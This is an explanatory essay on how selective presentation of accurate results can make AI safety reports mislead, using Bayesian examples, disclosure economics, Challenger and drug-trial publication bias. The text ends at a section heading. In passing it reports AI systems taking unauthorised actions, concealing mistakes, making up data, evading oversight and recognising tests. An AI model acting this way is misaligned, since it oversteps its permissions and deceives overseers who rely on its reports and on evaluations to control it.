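# Whether selective presentation can make individually accurate AI safety reports misleading

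## AI safety reports and the difference between false and misleading

AI safety reports are published documents in which a developer or outside evaluator states how dangerous an AI model is. Regulators, business customers, journalists and researchers use them to judge whether a model is safe enough, and few of these readers can repeat the tests themselves. A report can misinform them with a false statement, but it can also mislead them when every statement is true, if the author's selective presentation (the choice of which true facts to report, how prominently and in what words) leaves them believing something the author's full evidence does not support.

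### The documents and their readers

The most familiar of these documents is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to give its test results, safeguards and known limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5 opens by comparing the model's safety with that of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions). The card reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. A card may also cover two products, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does. These are a single model in two forms, and only Fable, the form for general use, has the extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so readers have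 to check which form each result describes.

Much of the safety content of a card comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with or carry out serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the development of a weapon. The results matter because developers' own policies call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of capability, known as thresholds. A model reaches one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. No single test score is enough to determine whether a model has reached that threshold. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached a separate threshold, for automating AI research,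 and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A risk report covers a company's models together instead of one release at a time. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each report gives the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence, the safeguards, and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's own specialists write the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the text and also decide whether deployment goes ahead. The report then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees get the full version, and the public gets a redacted one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can use a risk report to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even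 if it decides to carry on.

Outside evaluators sometimes publish in their own name. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of the Frontier Risk Report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information for the report but had no right to approve its text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found, however, that outside findings usually reach the public through the developers' own system cards, often with little detail about the method.

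The most demanding kind of document is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A system card can be just a collection of results, but a safety case must also explain why the results are enough. Typically the developer writes the case, a third party reviews it, and a board or a regulator makes the decision. Buhl and colleagues thought that a case for the models of 2024 could rest on dangerous-capability tests alone, with the argument that a model is safe enough because it is unable to do the harm.

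A decision to release a model, strengthen its safeguards or buy it may rest on a few pages written by someone else. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations and concluded that incomplete reporting of safety tests and known limits leaves outsiders with too little evidence to scrutinise claims about risk. Reports also serve as a record. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish how they assess and mitigate risks from their own internal use of AI, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that such a record helps regulators confront a developer whose safety claims later turn out to be "incomplete, inaccurate, or misleading". A fact-checker who goes through a report line by line will reliably find only the inaccuracies, and may miss omissions or a misleading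 overall impression.

### True sentences and false impressions

True statements could give a false impression long before AI. *Truth in the Ship's Log*, a joke printed in New Zealand's Bruce Herald on 8 May 1891, is about a ship's mate who gets drunk, which he very rarely does. The captain keeps the log that day and writes that the mate has been drunk all day. When the mate objects, the captain replies that the entry is true and had better stand. The mate then writes in the log that the captain has been sober all day, and when the captain objects angrily, the mate gives him the same reply.

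The mate's entry is true, but it misleads because officers use a logbook to record what is out of the ordinary. A note that the captain was sober today therefore suggests that on other days he is not. The captain's own entry is also misleading, though less so, since a stranger who read it would not learn that the mate hardly ever drank. Linguists still use the story. LibreTexts' *Sometimes we mean more than we say* opens its account of indirect meaning with a later version, in which the two men have a long-running quarrel about rum.

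Selective presentation can mislead through what the philosopher H. P. Grice called conversational implicature, in which a speaker means one thing by saying another and the hearer works out the meaning from the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* describes his theory. Hearers presume that a speaker is cooperating with them, which for Grice means saying only what the speaker believes and has grounds for, giving as much information as the purpose requires, being relevant, and being clear. When the literal words don't meet these standards, the hearer looks for a further thought that would make sense of them. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy, because a teacher with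 anything better to report would have reported it.

When a safety report mentions no alarming results, readers infer that the developer found none. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes a passage in which John Stuart Mill had, by 1867, described this kind of inference and its weak point. If someone mentions having seen some of your children today, you may infer that he didn't see them all, since he would probably have said so, but only if he knew how many there were. Similarly, a report's silence about a danger is reassuring only if the developer looked for that danger.

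A speaker can also cancel an implicature. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do, but adding "indeed, all do" removes that suggestion. Effective caveats in a safety report work the same way, by ruling out a conclusion that readers would naturally draw.

Two objections to Grice's theory matter here. The first is that conversations are often between adversaries. A defendant asked whether he was in the bank may say that he took his mother to hospital that day, counting on the jury to infer that he wasn't. A developer has a model to sell, so perhaps a wary reader should infer nothing from what it leaves out. But Anthropic's policy commits it to making its risk reports "direct, candid, and informative", putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and sharing what it finds. This gives readers good grounds to expect the worst finding to be in the document. The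 second objection is that the maxims predict too much. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do. By the same reasoning it should suggest that it is false that *several* do, but it doesn't. Predicting what a given paragraph will lead people to believe therefore also requires looking at actual readers and what they expect from this kind of document.

The mate is not a liar under the definition that Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, defended in her 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Saul holds that people lie when they say something they believe to be false while vouching for its truth, slips of the tongue and figures of speech aside. Her example of misleading without lying is President Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship". If the relationship was over by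 then, the statement was true, but it still misled anyone who took it to cover the past. Meibauer, however, argues in *Lying and falsely implicating* that the general definition of lying should include false implicatures.

Many people feel that misleading is less wrong than lying. Saul concluded that in general it is not because, in Webber's (2023) summary, the two need not differ in intention or outcome, or differ much in means. One defence of the common view, which Jonathan Adler found in Kant, is that a hearer who draws a false inference shares responsibility for it. Saul replied that a man who walks through a dangerous district with a full wallet helps to bring about his own robbery, but the mugger is no less guilty. The reviewer was not quite satisfied, since a misled hearer actively forms a belief, while a mugging victim need not do anything. This objection has some force in conversation,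 where the hearer could have asked another question, but much less for a system card, because most of its readers cannot see the records and have nobody to ask.

### A working test

A report is misleading if a reasonable reader would finish it believing something that the author's full evidence does not support. The full evidence includes unpublished runs, abandoned tests and doubts that staff raised internally. A reasonable reader is attentive and competent but has no inside knowledge. Whether a report is misleading is simpler to establish than whether anyone is to blame, and should be settled first.

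Anthropic uses a similar test in its policy. It counts a risk report as "significantly redacted" if the cuts remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, to the point where someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with the conclusions. The definition covers only marked redactions, not facts that the author left out of the draft, which leave no visible mark. Anthropic's own officers, board and trust decide whether a report meets the definition.

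Consider an invented passage from a system card:

> In our standard cyberattack evaluation the model completed 6 of 40 tasks. No run of that evaluation ended in a complete attack. We are releasing the model with our usual safeguards.

Now suppose that the developer also ran a later round. Engineers gave the model better tools and several attempts at each task, and it completed 22 of the 40. In three runs it completed an attack from start to finish. Every sentence of the passage is still true, because the words "standard" and "that evaluation" limit the figures to the earlier round. But the passage is misleading, because a reasonable reader will conclude that the model cannot yet complete an attack, when the developer has three records of it doing so. One more sentence giving the later results would have fixed this.

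The same words would have a different fault, or none, if the records behind them were different. If the developer had never run the evaluation and had made up the 6, the passage would be a fabrication. If the model had completed 16 tasks and somebody had dropped a digit, the passage would contain a factual error. Developers do correct such errors. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) amended its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, whose summary had put alignment risk at "low" while the body had "very low". The card had also described a change in grading that the company had not yet made when it ran the published tests. Corrections like these are straightforward because there is a wrong sentence to replace, whereas the invented passage has none.

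If the standard round is all the developer ever ran, and it plainly warns that better tools might well raise the score, then the reader's belief matches the evidence and the report is sound, even though the test is weak. In October 2024, looking back on its first year under its policy, Anthropic disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes a more recent case, Anthropic's warning in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the tests as evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. Such disclosures do not make the tests themselves any stronger. In a post that Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*,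 the company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Thorough documentation does not strengthen the tests either, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present it as proof of rigorous testing.

Omission is not a fault in itself. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and even at that length Anthropic had to leave things out. In the first report of the series, it said it was concentrating on a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks. Nobody could publish every test transcript, and hardly anyone would read them. An omission matters when it is material, meaning that the missing fact would have changed a reasonable reader's conclusion (courts and regulators have their own definitions).

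A report can also mislead without its author intending it to. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, a set of slides for statisticians, Saul (2021) imagined a health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling, without stopping to think that a shortage of tests will lead people to misread the figure. She called this negligent misleading. Whoever wrote the invented passage may never have heard of the later round of tests, particularly if another team ran it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports. Even if that is right, weak incentives do little to prevent unintentional misleading. Saul also considered a careful speaker whose words other people misuse, as when the official explains the shortage but an editor cuts the explanation from the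 clip.

The false impression can also be too alarming. The invented developer might have published only the 22 tasks and the three complete attacks, and left out that its engineers had given the model the network's passwords. A published list of incidents can mislead in a similar way. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes and made up data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures, as models evade oversight* reports that OpenAI chose the cases for what they reveal about how such behaviour arises and where safeguards fail. Cases chosen on that basis don't show how common the behaviour is, but a reader who sees six in a row may well draw a conclusion about its frequency. According to Realtid's *Avslöjandet*, OpenAI therefore stressed that these were individual cases and did not reflect how often the problems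 occur.

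## How selecting among true results changes a reader's conclusion

How far an omission can shift a reader's opinion is partly a matter of arithmetic. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, has a simple form for comparing two hypotheses, such as that a model is safe and that it is dangerous:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

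The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds that the model is safe unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

### Twenty tests, ten published

Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on a model. Each test gives a reassuring result with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.6 if it is dangerous. (The second figure is high because a single test often misses an ability the model has.) A reassuring result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Any other result has probability 0.1 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is dangerous, so it divides the odds by four, which more than cancels three reassuring results.

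Twelve of the tests give reassuring results and eight do not. The developer publishes ten of the twelve reassuring results, describes each accurately, and mentions no other tests. A reader's conclusion should depend on what she knows about how the developer chose which results to publish. This example assumes that she starts at even odds.

If she treats the ten results as the whole record, she multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times. The likelihood ratio is $1.5^{10}$, about 58, and she ends up about 98% confident that the model is safe.

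Now suppose she knows that the developer ran 20 tests and publishes ten reassuring results whenever it has at least ten. She then learns from the report only that at least ten of the 20 tests had reassuring results. This would almost always happen with a safe model, but it would also happen about 87% of the time with a dangerous one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.15, so her confidence that the model is safe rises only from 50% to about 53%, even though she doubts none of the published results.

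If she saw all 20 results, she would get a likelihood ratio of $1.5^{12} \times 0.25^{8}$, about 0.002, and would put the chance that the model is safe at about 0.2%. Twelve reassuring results out of 20 is the average for a dangerous model, whereas a safe model would average 18.

So the ten published results can leave a reader 98% confident when the developer's own evidence supports 0.2%. That 98% would be justified if the developer had run only those ten tests. A reader couldn't tell the two cases apart from the published figures, which don't show how many tests the developer ran.

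The calculation assumes that the tests are independent once we know which kind of model we have. Real tests of one model often share prompts, tools and blind spots, so ten passes are weaker evidence than ten independent passes would be, and 58 is too high. The eight bad results are weaker evidence too. The difference between the percentages therefore matters more than their exact values.

By the same arithmetic, selection can also cause false alarm. If 18 of the 20 tests had given reassuring results and somebody published only the other two, a reader who took those two at face value would put the chance of safety at about 6%. A reader who saw all 20 results would put it at about 99%.

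### The flights missing from the Challenger chart

Leaving out *good* results can also hide a danger. On 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, managers from NASA and from Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, discussed how cold might affect the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Heat had damaged these rings on several earlier flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the managers had compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage. Those temperatures were spread between 53 and 75 degrees Fahrenheit with no obvious pattern, so cold did not seem to make much difference.

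The commission then added the flights without damage. The 20 flights at 66 degrees or above had three incidents, while all four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage. The commission concluded that damage was almost certain if the joint was colder than 65 degrees. If we count one incident per flight and scatter the seven cases at random over the 24 flights, the chance that they would include the four coldest is about one in 300. The managers launched in colder conditions than on any earlier flight, a booster joint failed, and the seven people on board died.

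The managers' comparison was accurate about every flight in it, but it included only damaged flights, which can't show how often cold flights suffer damage. That also depends on how many cold flights came back undamaged, and none did. OpenAI's six published cases of misbehaviour similarly leave out the uneventful runs, so a reader cannot see which conditions make misbehaviour more likely.

The managers had in effect misled themselves by leaving out the undamaged flights. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever done a careful analysis of the full flight history, which would have revealed the link with cold. It did not find that anyone had left those flights out to deceive.

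Information also went missing on its way up the organisation. In January 1985 a shuttle had flown at 53 degrees, the coldest launch until then, and four of its booster joints had problems. Thiokol wrote in an 18-page analysis that low temperature had made it more likely that hot gas would get past a seal, but still judged the condition acceptable. By the top-level review on 21 February, the analysis had become a one-page chart. It called the risk acceptable "because of limited exposure and redundancy", and the commission found no mention of temperature in the report of that review. The chart had a problem beyond selectivity, because redundancy meant that a second ring would hold if the first one failed, and NASA had formally stopped counting on that in December 1982.

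The people who decided to launch Challenger did not know about the recent O-ring problems, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch after their own managers had approved it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### Why suspicious readers should be able to force the truth out

The reader who stopped at 53% protected herself by asking what the developer would have published in any case. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom took this idea further in separate papers in 1981. They argued that if readers are suspicious enough, an author who can stay silent but can't lie will end up disclosing everything, which economists call unravelling.

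In a simple example, each model has a true safety score from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely. A developer can publish its model's score or say nothing, and wants readers to think the score is as high as possible.

If every developer said nothing, readers would assume the average score, 3. A developer with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by publishing. But readers can work this out, so they take silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. This gives the developer with a 3 a reason to publish. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, with an average of 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes. Only the developer with a 1 is left, so readers can infer its score from its silence.

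The same reasoning would keep the reader of the 20 tests from being misled if she knew there were 20. She would see ten reassuring results and assume that the other ten were bad. The developer's best response would be to publish its last two reassuring results. The reader would then assume that the eight still missing were bad and arrive at 0.2%, the figure that the full record supports, so the developer would gain nothing by selecting.

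All this depends on strong assumptions. Publishing must cost the author nothing, and readers must know which conclusion the author wants them to reach. Most importantly, they must know that the evidence exists. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed what happens when they don't.

Suppose that half of the developers never tested their models and can't prove that they didn't. When a developer publishes no score, readers now can't tell whether it never tested, in which case its model would score 3 on average, or is hiding a bad score. If the developers with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, the models without published scores average about 2.6. A developer with a 3 still gains by publishing, but a developer with a 2 does not, so the unravelling stops there. Readers therefore assume a score of about 2.6 even for a model that scored 1, because they can't distinguish its developer from those that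 never tested.

The readers here have made no mistake, because 2.6 is the correct average. But the developer's evidence contradicts what they now believe about this particular model, so a report can mislead even an ideally rational reader. The 20 tests also illustrate this. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the developer ran ten tests or 20, and knows that it publishes ten reassuring results whenever it can. Bayes' rule gives her a probability of about 61%, and better reasoning can't lower that to 0.2% unless she knows how many tests the developer ran.

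### How people treat silence in experiments

Many readers are not suspicious enough even when they know that the author holds information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory with a simple two-player game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas they would have disclosed nearly everything if the argument held.

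The experimenters also asked players what they expected each other to do, which helps explain the result. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers overestimated how good the withheld information was, so senders benefited from withholding it.

The receivers were credulous when they did not get repeated feedback, but people may learn to distrust silence after finding out several times what had been left out. Readers of safety reports rarely get such feedback, because an omitted test result usually stays omitted, and a reader who drew the wrong conclusion never hears about it.

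A safety report is also harder to interpret than a move in this game. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points out that the sender in the 2021 experiment had only one attribute to disclose or withhold. When the sender has several, the receiver must also account for how the disclosed ones were selected, and draw conclusions from the pattern. Readers of a system card must do this with dozens of results.

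Another experiment suggests that compulsory disclosure is not a sufficient remedy. In *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2022), senders had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complex reports more than half the time, and benefited from doing so because receivers made systematic mistakes in working out what those reports meant.

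The reason for these mistakes is less clear. According to the abstract of the 2018 working paper on the same experiment, receivers understood that senders were using complexity to hide bad news, but it worked anyway. The published version leaves open whether receivers were naive about why senders used complexity or overconfident about their ability to understand complex reports. If overconfidence is the main cause, warning readers that authors bury bad news will not help much, because they will still think they can find it.

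I would not carry these results over to AI safety reports too directly, to borrow a caution that applies to most laboratory games. 

The experiments give no reason to expect that readers will reliably infer on their own that undisclosed results may be unfavorable. A VoxEU column on this research concludes that policymakers should help customers to understand "the sound of silence". A professional safety researcher does have more reason to read carefully than a player in a game, and a long report may be complicated simply because its subject is.

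### What the antidepressant literature left out

Measuring selection outside the laboratory requires a complete record of the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a nearly complete one for prescription drugs in the United States. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, state the methods in advance, and report the results those methods produce. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals.

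The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive. The journals contained 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive.

Of the 36 trials that the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 were published as successes, and only three were published in line with the FDA's judgment. In each of the 11, the drug had failed on the primary outcome, the measure that the company had named in advance as the test of whether the drug worked. The article instead presented some other, positive result as if it had been the main one. Nine of these articles left out the failed outcome, and two placed it below the positive result.

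If the journals had carried the same 51 trials but reported each one as the FDA judged it, 37 of them, or 73%, would have been positive. Non-publication alone would therefore have raised the share of successes from 51% to 73%. Articles that spun their results as positive raised it further, to 94%.

The same holds for the size of the benefit, which Turner and colleagues measured as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread in patients' results. In the FDA's data, the average was 0.31 for all the trials and 0.37 for the published ones. In the journal articles, it was 0.41. Somewhat more than half of the exaggeration came from missing trials, and the rest came from how the published trials were written up. A rule that only required companies to publish every trial would not have corrected the exaggeration in the write-ups.

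Selective publication exaggerated the benefit of these drugs, but the researchers also found that each drug did better than placebo, as Psychiatric News reported. Turner and colleagues could not say whether companies and authors had not submitted the articles, journals had rejected them, or both.

Even a careful reader of the journals would have had trouble noticing that trials were missing. Researchers often look for missing trials with a funnel plot, which charts each trial's result against its size or precision. The plot usually looks lopsided if small trials with poor results have gone unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* includes funnel plots of the published data for the 12 drugs, and none looked lopsided. This may be because the unpublished trials were nearly as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared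 with 153.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the 30 trials were positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were reported honestly in journals, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the researchers' count. The exaggeration of the benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when they counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

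Six of the remaining eight trials went unpublished, five of them for a single drug, vilazodone. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, show how an author can make results look better without hiding a trial. Neither trial had produced a significant result, but a single article pooled them and changed how it handled patients who had dropped out, which made the combined result significant. The abstract and the opening of the results section reported that combined result. The article also reported the two nonsignificant results, starting on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the trials using the original method, the benefit was small and not significant.

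Between the two groups of drugs, journals and then US law began requiring companies to register their trials publicly in advance. Turner and colleagues thought it reasonable to give these rules much of the credit, but allowed that lawsuits and bad publicity might have led to a similar improvement. They studied only the reporting of whether the drugs worked. They left to future research whether the reporting of *harms* had improved, which would be the closer parallel to an AI safety report.

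### Selecting from other people's research

An author who ran none of the tests can still mislead by selecting among other people's results. In 1954 the American tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that highlighted research favourable to cigarettes and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test how well such a strategy could work if every study in circulation were genuine.

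In their model, a group of scientists must choose between two treatments. Treatment A succeeds half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the scientists don't know this. In each round, those who favour B try it a set number of times, share the results with their neighbours in the network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A group of policymakers starts out leaning towards A and does no research, but listens to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the results and passes on to the policymakers only those that make A look better.

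In many versions of the model, the scientists correctly settled on B while the policymakers became nearly certain of A, even though nobody had faked a result or run a bad experiment.

The propagandist relies on honest studies that happen to point the wrong way, and small studies are far more likely to do so. If B works 55% of the time, it will succeed in fewer than half the patients in about 26% of ten-patient studies. With 1,000 patients, that happens in fewer than one in 1,000 studies. Weatherall and colleagues found that the propagandist had almost no influence once the studies were large enough or B's advantage was obvious enough.

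When each policymaker listened to a fixed number of scientists, adding scientists to the network often made matters worse, because it gave the propagandist more stray results to choose from. It helped when policymakers heard directly from a larger share of the scientists. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that outside evaluators' results usually reach the public through developers' own system cards. A developer can similarly choose among other people's genuine findings, and hiring more evaluators gives it more to choose from unless readers can also see the evaluators' work directly.

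Weatherall and colleagues describe the policymakers' average belief as a tug of war. In each round, the scientists multiply the policymakers' confidence in B by a factor above 1, and the propagandist multiplies it by a factor below 1. A longer debate brings the policymakers closer to the truth if the product of the two factors is above 1, and takes them further from it if the product is below 1.

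The policymakers in the model trust the propagandist more than they need to. The paper describes them as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them, but they treat the propagandist's results as though nobody had selected them, as the reader who reached 98% did. A policymaker who knew how the propagandist chose results would discount them heavily. The policymakers could also count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern remained.

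In a second version, the propagandist pays for its own research, using the same methods as everyone else, and publishes only the studies that favour A. Its best plan is to divide its budget into the smallest possible studies. With enough money for 1,000 observations, it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each. If B works 55% of the time, about 450 of them will be failures, and by publishing only those it can make B look as if it has never worked. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour B and leave the propagandist with nothing to publish. So a long list of small favourable tests is weaker evidence than one large test, unless the author also says how many small tests were run in total.

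Weatherall and colleagues then replaced the propagandist with a journalist who does not intend to mislead anyone. In every round, the journalist reports one result in favour of each treatment, repeating an old result if there is no new one. American broadcasters followed a similar rule from 1949 to 1987, when they had to treat controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. The policymakers, who now get all their information from the journalist, take longer to favour B, because equal time makes the evidence look evenly divided when most of it favours B.

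## Which tests and results reach a dangerous-capability report

The developer in the example of the 20 tests began choosing after it had its results, but real developers start much earlier. They decide which threats to test for, which version of the model to test and how hard to work at bringing out its abilities. Then they decide which runs to count, how to score them, which people to compare the model with and, finally, which results to publish. Each of these decisions can change the published figure without making it false.

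### Threats and model versions

A report can't contain a bad result for a threat that nobody tested. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it focused on what the model could do and did much less testing of whether the model would act against its developers' intentions. METR explained that it chose this focus because it thought limited capability was the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control over current models. Readers therefore know that it left the question of whether the model would act against those intentions mostly open.

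Developers also devote space to different threats. *AI Transparency Atlas*, a review of five developers' documents, found major differences in scope and emphasis. xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrated on topics such as refusals and resistance to attack, while Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 ranged from cyberattack exercises to the model's welfare. Safeguards can also affect how much detail a developer reports. Anthropic (2026) explains in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that it may say less about whether a model has crossed a threshold if the company already has the safeguards that threshold requires. That is reasonable as long as the safeguards work, but readers who doubt them have less evidence about what the model could do without them.

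Some tests happen only if the developer lets an outside body run them. In an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and withheld a newer model from the institute's pre-release tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Whatever the reason, the institute could not contribute a similar finding before the newer model came out.

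Developers also choose which version of the model to test. They save copies, called snapshots or checkpoints, at various points in training, and may add safeguards to the final one. Anthropic's card gives results for the final snapshots unless otherwise stated, and labels each result as being for Mythos 5 or for the safeguarded Fable 5. Mythos 5 was far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, at tasks such as writing software exploits. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards detect such requests and pass them to the older model. A card with only Fable 5's results would be accurate about the product most people can use, but readers would not learn what someone could do after getting around the safeguards or stealing the model.

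A comparison between two models is harder to interpret if the developer doesn't specify which version of each was tested. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported results from a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI didn't specify in that sentence whether Astra also ran without those safeguards. If Astra had them, some of the improvement may be due to the safeguards rather than the model.

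### Choosing among 27 variants

A developer with several finished variants of a model can test all of them and publish the result for only one. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers privately tested many variants there and published only the released variant's score. It reports 27 private variants from Meta in the period before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for image tasks. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

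Suppose that all 27 variants had been equally good. Their scores would still have differed, because each score depends on a limited number of votes. Call the variants' true level $\beta$ and the standard deviation of the noise (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the true level) $\sigma$. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, then on average

highest of 27 scores ≈ $\beta + 2\sigma$

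lowest of 27 scores ≈ $\beta - 2\sigma$

So a developer that published only the highest score would gain about two standard deviations without having improved anything.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that was the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation was about ten points, and the best of 27 identical copies would have scored about 20 points above the model's true score.

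LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but picking the higher score exploits this kind of noise. LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. It calculated that testing 50 variants would add only about 11 points once each had 3,000 votes, and that this gain would vanish as new users voted on the released model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the gain in its own simulation as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the scores would vary.

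LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also points out that the variant with the highest score may have been lucky or may really be better. Helping developers find the better one is part of a leaderboard's job. Singh and colleagues had also submitted two *different* versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

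LMArena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. That reply disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, because a developer can still use the private scores to decide which model to release. LMArena has since said that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it will label the winner's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in.

Singh and colleagues documented the private testing, but they couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so nobody outside Meta knows how much it gained from the testing. A separate complaint was that Meta had published Llama 4 results from an internal version of the model rather than the one it released. Meta denied this in 2025. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged"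 the results.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer that wanted to look safe would publish the lowest score. If 27 equally capable snapshots were each expected to complete 30 of 100 cyberattack tasks, the standard deviation would be about 4.6 tasks and the lowest of the 27 scores would be about 21. If the developer's policy required stronger safeguards at 25, that snapshot would appear to be under the limit, and the published score would still be accurate. A second test of that snapshot on new tasks would probably give a score near 30. A leaderboard retests models automatically as new votes come in, but a dangerous-capability test is repeated only if somebody decides to repeat it.

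If one snapshot really is less dangerous than the others, choosing it for release makes the product safer, and its low score partly reflects that difference. To guard against luck, Anthropic takes a sensible precaution described in its card. It tests several snapshots and bases its decision on the trend during training as well as on the release candidates.

A related problem arises when developers use test results to guide training. A model adjusted repeatedly until it passes may have learned to pass those particular tests. Critics raised this about Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4. Anthropic staff replied that they had not adjusted the model very hard against their alignment tests, and that when they had used one test heavily in training, they gave more weight to others. They acknowledged that they had not kept the tests used in training strictly separate from the others.

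### Test set-up and elicitation

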